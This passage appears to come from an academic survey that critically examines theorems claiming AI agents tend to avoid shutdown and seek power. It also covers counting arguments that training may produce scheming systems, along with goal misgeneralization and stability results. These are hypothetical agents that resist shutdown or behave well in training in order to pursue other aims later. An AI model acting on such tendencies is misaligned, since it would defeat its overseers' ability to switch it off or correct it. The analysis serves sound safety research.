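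The critic's most far-reaching example was an action log, a record of everything the agent has chosen to do. Suppose a robot makes ten choices, each between two actions, and the first is whether to switch off. The log keeps recording its choices even when they no longer affect the house. After either first choice, the robot can produce 2⁹ = 512 different complete logs. If every complete log gets its own random reward, the best one is equally likely to begin with switching off or with staying on. Adding the log therefore removes the tendency to avoid shutdown, even though it changes nothing about the robot or the house except how much the state records.

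Turner accepted this and said the problem lay in the goals. For any sequence of actions, it is easy to write a reward function over logs that favours it, so most reward functions over logs favour nothing in particular. Ordinary goals, such as being in the library, don't depend on the log, and they still give the robot the same reason to stay on. He also found the log unnatural, because it records an agent's choices even after the agent is destroyed. The critic suggested that real environments may contain something similar, such as security camera footage, and that in a deterministic, reversible world the present state usually reveals all past actions. Turner replied that a destroyed agent can't influence the footage. The critic then proposed an agent shut in a box, where it can still act but affects almost nothing outside.

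Turner's main reply is convincing, but it weakens the appeal of the orbits, which seemed to make assumptions about the agent's goal unnecessary. He now has to assume that realistic goals ignore certain differences between states. That assumption restores shutdown avoidance in the log example, but in Dreamland it removes the large majority for the sheep. Whoever applies the theorem has to decide which differences matter to the agents in question, and the result can depend on that decision.

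### Whether the agent could easily have had another goal

Thorstad's remaining objection would apply even if everyone agreed on the list of states. His example uses the environment that Turner and colleagues use throughout their paper, in which an agent can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. Suppose the agent values shutdown at 3, both places in the left room at 2, both places in the right room at 1, and the three states it only passes through at 0. It will shut down. Swapping the 3 with one of the 1s makes it go right, and swapping the 3 with a suitable 2 makes it go left.

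If the agent is far-sighted, shutdown is the single best choice in only 321 of the reward function's 1,680 shuffled variants, or 19%. But the agent has the original values and acts on those. Thorstad calls facts about the other variants "motivationally inert" because they play no part in what the agent wants or does.

In the 2024 version, he distinguished two ways of reading a claim about "most" variants. It could describe how the agent itself reasons, but an agent that is unsure about its reward has already allowed for this uncertainty in its beliefs, so the shuffling gives it nothing further to consider. Or it could mean that, with slightly different designers or training, the agent could easily have ended up with a shuffled version of its values. This second reading is more natural, but it needs an argument that such small differences could easily have produced the shuffled values.

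Thorstad doubts that the share of permuted reward functions favouring an action shows how likely an agent is to take it. He can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. A different upbringing would not easily have reversed these values. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 gives 24 ways to assign the four values, and only 6 of them make helping her the best choice. The share that favours a crime rises from 1/2 to 3/4, but he is no more likely to commit one. He expects a superintelligent system with a reasonable capacity for moral learning to resemble him in this respect.

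His evidence for that last step is weak. He cites research on the moral judgments of language models, and reports that the chatbot GPT-4o, when asked whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up cancer research, said it would not. What a chatbot writes about an imaginary case reveals little about which goals a trained agent would act on. But his logical point doesn't depend on this evidence. Anyone who wants to turn a share of the orbit into a probability has to explain why the variants should count equally.

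Turner and colleagues noticed the problem. They compare the members of an orbit to voters, and they say in a footnote that "most" gives each member equal weight, although in practice people may be more likely to specify some than others. They also say that someone without prior information should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking, but they grant that we know something about what designers intend.

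The proof uses a swap that pairs each reward function favouring shutdown with one favouring staying on, and a defence of equal weights could start from this pairing. If the second function is always at least as likely to arise as the first, then avoiding shutdown is at least as probable as shutdown. But a designer who wants a working off switch will try to make the second function less likely. We can't learn from the theorem how far such efforts succeed.

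A large majority does leave some room for error. With three equally accessible places, each arrangement that favours shutdown would have to be more than twice as likely as each of the others for shutdown to be more likely than not. With a hundred places, it would have to be more than 99 times as likely. So a modest bias towards safe goals may not be enough in an environment with many options. But Thorstad's crime example shows why this isn't a general defence. Adding bad options increases the bias required, but a decent upbringing can supply that larger bias because it rules out the new crimes along with the old ones.

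We could settle for the weaker conclusion, which Thorstad grants, that designing an agent takes some judgment. Where its conditions hold, the theorem gives a precise reason not to choose a reward function without thinking about shutdown. It doesn't provide an estimate of how often a careful designer will fail.

### Counting arguments about trained networks

A similar dispute arose over neural networks. The post *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the general pattern: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Training is supposed to be such a reason, so the argument depends on whether it is.

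In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) criticized an argument of this kind that Joe Carlsmith had discussed. The argument concerns scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. The argument is that very many goals would give a system a reason to scheme, while a system that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope's criticism also applies to anyone who reads a share of an orbit as a probability, though they were not writing about Turner's theorems.

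They constructed a parallel argument with a false conclusion. In their example, a network is trained to add four-digit numbers using 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and almost all of the functions that fit the 992 examples give wrong answers on the rest. By counting, we should expect the network to memorize its examples and fail on new ones. In practice, such networks generalize to problems they haven't seen. Larger networks can represent even more bad functions, yet they usually generalize better than small ones.

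Training can also reach the bad solutions, but ordinary training avoids them. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit their training examples but do badly on other data. These networks got nearly every training example right but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training found a network that scored 98.5%, even though many of the bad networks had similar parameters.

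Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every outcome the same probability if we have no reason to favour any. The probabilities then depend on how we divide up the outcomes. A falling die could come to rest at any angle, and if all angles were equally likely, it would often stand on a corner. If we only distinguish between an event happening and not happening, every event has a probability of 50%. Dreamland and the action log are examples of the same problem.

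They also discuss the philosopher Michael Huemer's suggestion to apply the principle only to variables that explain the others. This does not clearly help Turner and colleagues. A reward function helps to explain behaviour, but designers choose the reward function, and the goal that a network learns depends on its training, so earlier variables explain both.

In a reply to Belrose and Pope, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger agreed that counting functions is a mistake, but said that his own arguments were about parameter settings, or about a mathematical preference for short programs. Many more settings of a network's parameters may produce a general rule for addition than produce any one list of memorized answers, and in that case counting parameter settings would predict generalization. Hubinger conceded, however, that nobody yet understands the space of parameters well enough to make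 such arguments effectively. Another reply was that overfitting was a real problem until engineers found the right techniques, so its absence today doesn't show that people were wrong to expect it, or that scheming will be absent before anyone has found a technique against it.

Carlsmith preferred a looser version of the counting argument, in which there seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so the possibility deserves serious weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope answered that people could have said the same about overfitting. Their comparison shows that relying on a count alone can lead to badly wrong predictions about training, but it doesn't show that training gives systems the goals we want. If their title means that no count could be evidence, the comparison doesn't support it.

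Known failures suggest weighting possible goals by how well they fit an agent's training. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in places with plenty of keys, collected the keys and ignored the chests. This mistake was understandable because keys and chests had gone together during training. Permuting all rewards would give just as much weight to the goal of standing next to a wall. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár later took a step in this direction by counting only the goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training.

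## The extension to retargetable decision-makers

One objection to applying Turner and colleagues' theorems is that they concern optimal policies, which training rarely produces. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (NeurIPS 2022), Turner and Tadepalli argue that agents tend to keep their options open, whether or not they choose optimally, whenever permuting their settings can switch their choice from a small set of outcomes to a larger one. They call this property *retargetability*. If they are right, the theorem about optimal agents was a special case, and Omohundro's argument assumed more rationality than it needed.

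### From one swap to several

The main example reduces the game Pac-Man to three final outcomes. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can finish with a cherry or an apple. Suppose he values these outcomes at 10, 5 and 0 in some order and picks the best one.

If death is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, he goes left. Swapping the values of death and the cherry gives 5, 10 and 0, so he goes right for the cherry. Swapping death and the apple gives 0, 5 and 10, so he goes right for the apple. The only other order that ranks death first is 10, 0 and 5, and the same two swaps turn it into 0, 10 and 5, and into 5, 0 and 10. All four results are different, so he chooses death under two of the six possible orders and survival under the other four.

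In the theorem on optimal policies, one swap implies that at least as many reward functions favour survival as favour death. If there are two swaps that never lead to the same result, at least twice as many favour survival as favour death.

Turner and Tadepalli generalize this to any rule that takes some setting, such as a list of utilities, and returns the probability of each outcome. Let A be the set containing death and B the set containing the two fruits. The rule is *simply retargetable* from A to B if some permutation turns every setting that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. It is *n-fold retargetable* if every orbit has n permutations that do this, the permuted settings are all among those under consideration, and two different permutations never produce the same setting, even from different starting points.

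By Theorem 3.6, the settings that favour B then outnumber those that favour A by at least n to 1 in every orbit. The proof is short. Suppose k settings in an orbit favour A. Each of the n permutations turns them into k different settings that favour B, since a permutation never merges two settings into one. The n groups don't overlap, so at least n × k settings in the orbit favour B.

An example in the paper's appendix shows why the groups must not overlap. It describes a rule that favours death under three of the six orders and survival under the other three. Swapping death with either fruit always turns an order that favours death into one that favours survival. But both swaps lead to the same three orders, so survival is favoured under only as many orders as death, instead of twice as many.

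Neither the theorem nor its proof involves an environment, a reward or time. The result is therefore very general, but anything specific to AI has to come from showing that a particular decision rule is retargetable.

### Rules that do not maximize

We can show that many rules are retargetable without knowing how they choose. Suppose only that the probability of each outcome depends on the utilities and not on what the outcomes are. If death and the cherry trade utilities, they then trade probabilities too. Now take an order of utilities that makes death more likely than survival, and write P for the probabilities before the trade and P′ for those after it:

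P′(survival) ≥ P′(cherry) = P(death) > P(survival) ≥ P(cherry) = P′(death)

The two ≥ signs hold because taking the cherry is one way of surviving. Survival is therefore more likely than death after the trade. The same reasoning works for the apple, and it doesn't require Pac-Man to prefer higher utilities.

Turner and Tadepalli prove a version for every decision rule whose choice probabilities depend only on the options' expected utilities. If B contains n copies of A, at least n times as many utility functions in each orbit lead the agent to favour B as lead it to favour A. Besides maximizers, this covers agents that choose the worst outcome, agents that draw a few options at random and take the best, and "Boltzmann-rational" agents, which sometimes choose worse outcomes but are exponentially more likely to choose better ones.

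It also covers *satisficers*, which settle for anything good enough. A satisficer might seem to avoid the problem with Bostrom's paperclip maker, which could always use more resources to check its work. In the paper, a satisficer chooses at random among all outcomes whose utility reaches a threshold. The table gives Pac-Man's chance of survival under four rules, with the satisficer's threshold set at 3.

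| Death | Cherry | Apple | Maximizer | Minimizer | Satisficer | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 67% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 67% |

For the satisficer, two orders favour survival, none favours death and four are ties. Turner and Tadepalli write in a caption that two-thirds of the orders strictly favour survival under each rule they tabulate, but in their own figures for the satisficer only a third do. The theorem still holds, because it leaves out ties and no order favours death, but "twice as many" means little when the comparison is with zero.

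The result also depends on the satisficer choosing at random among acceptable outcomes. A satisficer that took the nearest acceptable outcome would not meet the condition, because its choice would depend on distance as well as utility. If being off were acceptable and close by, it might switch itself off.

A similar restriction applies to *quantilizers*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximizers. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over options, ranks them by utility, and draws from the top fraction according to their base probabilities. Turner and Tadepalli prove their result only for a base distribution that gives every option the same probability. They conjecture that it also holds if every option in the larger set is at least as probable as every option in the smaller one. But a designer would presumably choose a base distribution that favours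 safe behaviour. If the distribution gives shutdown a probability of 90% and the agent draws from all of it, the agent shuts down 90% of the time whatever its utilities.

The setting can also be something other than a list of utilities. In another example, it is a number from 1 to 6, and Pac-Man dies only if the number is 1. Swapping 1 for any other number saves him. By contrast, a rule that always chooses death is not retargetable towards survival, because no change to the setting changes its choice.

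These results suggest that making an agent less ambitious may not be enough, and that designers may do better to bias its choice towards safe outcomes in a way that its utilities can't override. This is useful advice that the story of the chess robot doesn't obviously contain. Designers still have to work out which outcomes are safe and how to build in the bias.

### Choosing actions and choosing outcomes

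Turner and Tadepalli use the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* to connect the theorem with learning. In this adventure game, the player avoids deadly traps and collects treasure. It has been notoriously difficult for AI systems because it rarely awards points.

Turner and Tadepalli first consider only the player's opening move, which can be up, down, left, right or jump. A simple learner tries moves for 100 rounds. In each round, it usually repeats the move with the highest estimated reward, but explores one of the others with probability ε. Each move always gives the same reward, so trying it once is enough to learn its value. At the end, the learner settles on the move it rates highest. If that is "down", swapping the rewards of "down" and any other move would make the learner settle on the other move instead. They conclude that the learner is 4-fold retargetable away from "down".

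Their proof treats the probability that the learner finds the best move as roughly 1, but their lower bound for it is 1 − (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰, which is 92% for ε = 0.1 and only 22% for ε = 0.01. The argument therefore works only if the learner explores enough, although they state the result without fixing ε.

Retargetability over moves can have the opposite effect from the one the paper's title suggests. Suppose there are five opening moves and all of them except "down" kill the player. A rule that is retargetable over moves still favours the four fatal moves under most settings, so it usually gets the player killed. A rule has to be retargetable over eventual outcomes to tend to keep the player alive.

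The same distinction applies to random choice. Suppose survival requires ten correct moves in a row, with two options each time, and leads to 99 different final outcomes, while any mistake leads to the same outcome, death. A player who moves at random survives with probability 1/1024. A player who picks one of the 100 outcomes at random, and then makes the moves that lead to it, survives with probability 99/100. The random choosers in the theorem's long-run applications are of this second kind.

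### Leaving the first room

Turner and Tadepalli then ask whether an agent will leave the first room of the game within 1,000 steps. They divide the screens it could see at the end into those it can reach only by leaving the room and the rest. If the reward depends on the final screen, and every screen can have any reward, an agent that maximizes reward is n-fold retargetable towards leaving. Here n is the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number of other screens, rounded down.

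They never calculate this ratio, but they argue that it must be very large because a player who leaves can find more rooms, collect more items and reach more combinations of points. That is plausible, and they do prove the result on the assumption that leaving offers at least as many screens as staying does. The proof also allows for a player who leaves and comes back. That player may end on a screen that counts as "staying", so counting screens can only understate how often players leave.

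Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that a reward function that gives every screen an arbitrary number would look like noise to a person, so they also consider rewards that depend only on the items the player holds at the end, with one weight each for keys, swords, torches and amulets. The first room contains a key, and the player can find the other three kinds of item outside. The key's weight can be swapped with any of the other three, so the guaranteed ratio falls from a huge number to 3.

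The real tendency could be stronger than this lower bound. But most of the screens that produced the enormous ratio make no difference to an agent whose objective depends only on its inventory.

The maximizer in these proofs could find the best screen by searching through every possible sequence of moves. Nobody can do this in practice, so Turner and Tadepalli turn to reinforcement learning and discuss DQN (deep Q-network), a well-known algorithm for playing Atari games. The basic version scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, according to results by Arun Nair and colleagues, and Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never collected the first key. It therefore never received any item rewards, and changing the weights on those rewards would not have changed its training. The key also opens the way out, so DQN stays in the first room whatever the weights are. This makes it non-retargetable, but unlike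 the rule that always chooses death, it would respond to other rewards if it could find them.

They next imagine an algorithm that can explore three more rooms and find a sword, with a different positive weight on each item. They argue that if the algorithm stays in the first room, the key must have more weight than the sword, so swapping the two weights will make it leave to get the sword. But the inventories they list as available outside include one with both a sword and a key. A perfect collector would leave to get both under any positive weights, so the swap is needed only for an algorithm that fails to find that better combination.

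Finally, they consider Go-Explore, a system that solved the game by exploring much more effectively. They expect it to be highly retargetable because it can discover many final inventories and remember how to reach them. More generally, they speculate that algorithms become more impressive partly by becoming more retargetable, since a useful training method should work for many tasks.

This prediction implies that a stronger algorithm is more likely to show the tendency even if its goals haven't changed. It suggests that a weak system may accept shutdown only because it can't find a way to avoid it, so its good behaviour is little evidence of how a stronger system trained the same way would behave. Researchers could test the prediction by swapping rewards, retraining several algorithms and checking how often their behaviour follows the swap. The paper reports no such experiment, and its claims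 about DQN and Go-Explore rest on other people's results and informal reasoning.

The step from the game to the real world is even more speculative. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that a highly capable agent may pursue goals it has formed internally, and that different rewards would give it different goals. If so, they expect most reward functions to produce agents that seek power. They call this speculation, and in a footnote they warn that a reward function need not describe what a trained agent is trying to achieve. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that a procedure that gradually approaches optimal behaviour will show the tendency after some finite time.

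### From half to three-quarters

The theorem on optimal policies left open whether a larger surplus of options guarantees a larger majority of reward functions. The new paper shows that it does. In Turner and colleagues' running example, a far-sighted agent can shut down or stay for good in any of three other states. The reward for shutdown can be swapped with the reward for each of these states, so n is 3. Avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal for at least three-quarters of the reward functions in every orbit, whereas the earlier theorem guaranteed only half.

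The three-quarters figure is specific to this environment. In general, the guaranteed share, including ties, is n/(n + 1). If an agent can stay in any of 99 states besides the off state, the share is 99%. Turner and colleagues reached that figure in 2019 for identically distributed rewards, and the new result extends it to every orbit. Turner's summary in his dissertation is that a greater proportion of settings lead to power-seeking as the power at stake increases.

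The formula counts only whole copies, so its guarantee is weaker than it could be when the numbers don't divide evenly. With two final states on one side and three on the other, it guarantees only half of the reward arrangements. If the five rewards are all different, the best state is among the three in 60% of the arrangements. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture a general rule that would give such fractions, but they do not prove it.

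Majorities of this kind can also run in a circle, as votes sometimes do. Suppose a robot has three settings, and we can permute them freely. They give it the following chances of ending up in each place:

| Setting | Off | Library | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 |
| 2 | 2/6 | 1/6 | 3/6 |
| 3 | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |

Under two of the three settings, the robot is more likely to be off than in the library. It is also more likely to be in the library than in the workshop under two settings, and more likely to be in the workshop than off under two. So "tends to choose one over the other" doesn't always give a ranking, even when each majority is 2 to 1.

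The stronger bound puts a number on Omohundro's "almost any goal", and nobody could have obtained that number from the chess robot alone. But it is still a share of the goals in an orbit, so even a 99.9% guarantee is weak evidence about real agents unless there is a reason to count the shuffled goals equally.

### Whether optimality was ever the cause

The best candidate for a discovery in this paper is that optimality did not produce the tendency. Omohundro's argument was about the rational agent of economics, and Turner and colleagues built perfect rationality into their model. The chain of inequalities for Pac-Man shows that the count gives the same result for a wide range of agents that are nothing like a perfectly rational one. The result passes the test of correcting the intuition, but it is also a further theorem removing an unrealistic assumption.

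The obvious objection is that the criterion has become too weak to describe seeking. An agent that chooses its outcome uniformly at random meets it, although such an agent doesn't aim at survival or at keeping options open. A rule that always picks the cherry also meets it, even though changing the rule's settings never changes what it does. The definition only requires permutations to redirect settings that favour death, and this rule has no such settings, so it counts as n-fold retargetable for every n.

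The survival table makes the objection stronger. Averaged over the six orders, Pac-Man's chance of survival is 2/3 for the maximizer, the minimizer, the satisficer and the random chooser. By symmetry, any rule that depends only on utilities and always chooses something must give death, the cherry and the apple the same total probability across all the orders. The average chance of death is therefore 1/3 for any such rule, and it reflects only the fact that death is one of three outcomes. The rules differ in which orders of utilities lead to death, but the average doesn't show this.

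The informal thesis makes a stronger claim. As Thorstad describes it, many agents will find that power helps them achieve their goals and will pursue it for that reason. A random chooser has no goals, so it can't pursue power for that reason. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a post written before the extension, avoids the question of motive by defining instrumental convergence as optimal agents being more likely to take one action than another. That definition suits a theorem about frequencies, but it still refers to optimal agents, and removing optimality leaves only a claim about frequencies.

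Motive matters because it affects how a robot responds to interference. If an operator blocks the robot's usual route to the library, a robot that wants to be there will look for another route, while one that merely happened to turn in that direction may stop. People who worry about shutdown have the first kind of robot in mind, and we can't tell the two kinds apart by counting final outcomes.

One reasonable reply depends on how the paper models random choice. In the Montezuma example, the agent first picks a final screen at random and then picks a policy that reaches it, which requires great skill. If the screen is many rooms away, the agent has to stay alive to get there, and it will avoid anything that would stop it. This is instrumental behaviour in Omohundro's sense, even though the agent chose its goal at random.

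So the agent doesn't have to choose its goal well, or even for a reason, but it does have to be good at reaching it. The theorem covers the choice between outcomes and assumes this ability, except in the small learning examples. "Optimality was never the cause" is therefore right about how agents choose between outcomes but misleading if it suggests that competence doesn't matter. The discussion of DQN also shows that competence matters, since an algorithm won't tend to leave a room if it can't find the way out.

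The extension is still more than a restatement of the intuition. It separates two things that the word "rational" had combined, and it suggests examining how easily a training process can redirect an agent and how far that agent can get. It leaves open which goals training is likely to produce. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramár addressed part of that question by applying the definition of multiple retargetability to agents that behave optimally on their training data.

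## The extension to agents that learn a goal in training

Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption that agents are optimal, but they still counted goals that no training process would plausibly produce. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár of DeepMind count only the goals that fit what an agent did in training. According to the title, trained agents are likely to have a reason to seek power, and this lets us predict what they will do in new situations, but the theorem is only about avoiding shutdown.

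### Goals that fit the training data

Training can fail to determine which goal an agent learns, as experiments with the video game CoinRun show. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and tested them on levels with the coin somewhere else. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue a goal other than the one its designers rewarded.

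In training, running to the end and getting the coin earned the same rewards, so the training data fit both goals. Krakovna and Kramár call the set of all such goals the *training-compatible goal set*. A reward function belongs to this set if, in every state the agent visited in training, the action the trained agent would choose is the best one available under that function.

For CoinRun, they mention two types of compatible reward function, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end of the level. Their definition allows many more, because a reward function can assign any number to a state the agent never visited in training, and the proof depends on this freedom. For example, a function that rewards reaching the coin in the training levels and standing against the left wall in all other levels may fit the training data just as well.

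### Moving the shutdown reward

Suppose a robot was trained entirely in one house, and its owners then move it to another. In the new hallway, it can switch itself off or enter one of nine rooms, where it can stay indefinitely. It visited none of these places in training, and it can't return to the old house.

In Krakovna and Kramár's model, the off state gives its reward once, when the robot enters it, while a room gives its reward at every step the robot is there. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10, counted from arrival. Suppose a compatible goal gives 20 for shutting down, 1 for the kitchen and less than 1 for each of the other rooms. The robot should switch itself off, since 20 is more than the 10 it would get from staying in the kitchen. If we swap the rewards of the off state and the kitchen, the kitchen is worth 200 and shutdown only 1, so the robot should stay on.

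Krakovna and Kramár argue that the swapped goal still fits the training data, because the robot saw neither the room nor the off state in training, so the swap changes none of the rewards it received. The same swap works with each of the other eight rooms. Different swaps never produce the same goal, even when applied to different starting goals. After a swap, the room that received the shutdown reward has a higher reward than the off state or any of the other eight rooms, so we can identify the swap and undo it.

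This meets the conditions of Turner and Tadepalli's theorem on multiple retargetability. Compatible goals that favour staying on outnumber those that favour shutdown by at least nine to one, so at least 90% of the compatible goals avoid shutdown. If training picks one of them at random, the robot has at least a 90% chance of staying on.

In the general case, *recurrent states*, which the agent can return to again and again with certainty, take the place of the rooms. A recurrent state is suitable if the agent can be sure of reaching it and its expected number of visits, after discounting, is more than 1. With n suitable states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

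### Discounting and the sign of the rewards

Krakovna and Kramár list their simplifying assumptions and ask for work on how likely those assumptions are to hold. The assumption of weak discounting is mild. A room next to the hallway is suitable at any positive discount rate γ, because the robot can get there as quickly as it could have switched off, and can then stay. A room reached on the second step is suitable if γ is above 0.5, and one reached on the fifth step if γ is above about 0.72.

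The proof also requires that no reward is negative. Suppose the robot gets a single reward of −5 for shutting down and a reward of −1 for each step it spends in any room. At γ = 0.9, staying in a room gives a total discounted reward of −10, so the robot should switch itself off. If we swap the rewards for being off and being in the kitchen, the totals become −1 for shutdown and −50 for staying in the kitchen, and remain −10 for the other rooms, so the robot should still switch itself off.

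In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter had already proved a similar result for an idealized agent that knows exactly how its environment works. They define death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations, and show that the agent treats death like a state where every future reward is 0. The agent therefore avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and another action has a positive expected reward, but seeks death if rewards are always negative. Shifting the range of rewards from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] can turn a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one, although adding a constant to every reward usually makes no difference in reinforcement learning.

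The assumption about the sign of rewards makes no difference in Turner and colleagues' model, where the off state gives a reward at every step, like any other state. Krakovna and Kramár need the assumption because their off state gives a reward only once. If it gave one at every step, swapping its reward with that of a room next to the hallway would work for rewards of any sign.

Rewarding shutdown only once also makes it the best choice much less often than the bound suggests. Suppose the rewards of the ten places are random numbers between 0 and 1. If the off state gives its reward at every step, it has a 1/10 chance of being the best choice. If it gives its reward once and γ is 0.9, that reward has to be at least ten times that of the best room, which has a probability of one in ten billion. The 90% guarantee is correct in both cases. But a simulation of the model would show an overwhelming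 tendency to stay on, caused by how the model rewards shutdown rather than by anything the agent learned.

### Which places have to be new

The proof doesn't need the remaining assumption about the environment, which is that the agent can't get from the new situation to any state it visited in training. If the robot could walk back to the old house, we could still swap the off state with each of the nine new rooms without changing the old rewards.

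It does require that the robot could not have walked from the old house to the new one. Suppose there was a door between them, which the robot never used because the old library gave a reward of 3 at every step, 30 in total. Shutdown in the new house gave only 20, so staying in the library was optimal. After the swap, the new kitchen gives 20 at every step, so the robot should have gone through the door during training. Its training behaviour is no longer optimal, so the swapped goal is not in the compatible set. Krakovna and Kramár don't state this condition. CoinRun satisfies it, because a player can't walk from one level into another, but an agent that works in the same building where it trained might not.

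The off state also has to be new. If the owners switched the robot off every evening during training, and being off is the same state in both houses, the swap changes a reward the robot has already received. We could treat being off in the new house as a separate state, but then the result depends on how we list the states, as it did with the "game over" screen in Pac-Man.

### Whether training picks a goal at random

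The conclusion depends most on the assumption that the agent's goal is drawn at random from those that fit its training. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this assumption implies training teaches an agent nothing about situations outside its training data. You may never have found someone's pet albino snake unattended, but you would walk away from it because you have learned not to steal. If your goal were drawn at random from those that fit your past, the chance that you would walk away would be at most 1/2, and more bad options would lower it, as in Thorstad's example about crime.

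He also points out that "equally likely" is not well defined when there are infinitely many reward functions, as there are if a reward can be any number. This problem is less serious than the one with the snake, since it seems fixable, for example by allowing only a finite list of rounded values.

The CoinRun experiments support his objection. Almost none of the compatible reward functions would make an agent run competently to the end of an unfamiliar level, yet the trained agents did so. If the reward function were drawn at random from the compatible ones, more varied training levels would make no difference to how the agent behaves in levels it hasn't seen. But Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' pursuit of it in new ones. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins scattered over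 the last 20% of each training level, and the agent learned to get coins anywhere in a level.

Agents don't always generalize as their designers would like. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and the agents learned to go to the corner. They kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region. Another agent, which had learned to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, although colour and shape had been equally good guides in training.

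Langosco and colleagues attribute such preferences to *inductive biases*, the tendencies of a network and its training method to learn some things more easily than others. To predict whether a trained agent will avoid shutdown, we need to know which goals these biases favour, and we can't learn that by counting compatible goals.

A defender of the theorem could answer that it predicts only one choice, and that the goals training favours may lead to the same choice. A player has to stay alive both to get coins and to run to the end. This is reasonable, but it applies Omohundro's argument to two likely goals and doesn't use the theorem's count of goals.

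### Whether there is a goal, and language models

Krakovna and Kramár also assume that the agent learns a goal, by which they mean some internal representation of outcomes it favours and disfavours. They simplify this to a reward function. CoinRun doesn't establish this assumption either. In a later experiment, reported in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A program that cycled at random between three ways of moving right got it in about 55.5%, and the small difference may only reflect that the trained agent had learned to avoid monsters and lava. The agent might have been pursuing the right-hand end of the level, or it might have had only a habit of moving right, which would give it no reason to resist shutdown.

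All of this concerns agents that learn by reinforcement in games and similar environments. Krakovna and Kramár don't discuss language models, for which Thorstad thinks the random draw is especially implausible. He cites research indicating that language models represent general features of a situation, such as theft, and apply them imperfectly to new cases. It is less clear whether they have goals about their own shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which relies on the power-seeking theorems, treats it as an open question whether today's leading systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable.

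A recurrent state is also hard to define for a language model. If a state is the whole text of a conversation so far, the model can't return to an earlier state while the conversation continues, because the text only grows. There would then be nothing to swap with the off state, so the theorem would give no bound. We could describe the states more coarsely, for example by the task the model is working on. The model could then return to a state, but many of the states would be familiar from training.

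### What the count adds

The result connects training to a prediction, which the earlier theorems did not. It also shows that retargetability is fruitful in Carnap's sense, because Krakovna and Kramár only had to find a suitable family of swaps and could use the 2022 theorem for the counting. They no longer give weight to goals that contradict an agent's training, which removes one objection to the orbits. But as *The Veto Variable* puts it, this moves the idealization from optimality to training-compatibility "rather than discharging it".

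The conclusion was not new, since Langosco and colleagues had already written that a system that competently pursues the wrong goal might prevent its operators from shutting it down. The theorem adds the condition that neither the off state nor the alternatives to it appeared in training. This suggests that designers should include shutdown in training. Taken literally, the random draw implies that this would help only in the exact states they included, but the coin experiments give some reason to expect a wider effect.

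*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) develops a training method that relies on levels where the intended goal and the substitute goal lead to different behaviour. For the method to work, designers must be able to train on such levels before deployment and reliably reward the right behaviour in them. Shutdown may be a difficult case, because nobody can safely train a powerful system in a situation where it could really prevent its own shutdown.

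### Smaller changes between training and use

Krakovna and Kramár consider an agent whose new situation has no states in common with its training. The later paper *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) considers small, measurable changes instead. It examines whether an agent that shuts down in one environment will still do so in a similar one.

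For agents that are close to optimal for a known reward function, the similarity of two environments is measured by comparing the rewards of their states and where the actions lead. Suppose that in one environment, every policy whose value is within ε of the optimum shuts down within N steps on average. Then in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the optimum shuts down within N + 1 steps on average.

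This result has an exception, called "playing dead" in the paper. The new environment may contain a state almost identical to being off, except that the agent has a tiny chance of waking up again. An arbitrarily small change to the environment can create such a state, and then nearly optimal agents may never shut down. The theorem therefore requires that no other state be too similar to the off state.

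Their other result gives a limit on how fast the probability of shutdown can fall as the environment changes. It covers fixed policies that respond smoothly to small changes in their input. They apply it to language models, where a state includes the numbers the model uses to represent its input and an action is the next piece of text. It needs no reward function, so it doesn't matter whether the model has learned a goal, which goal that is, or whether its rewards are negative.

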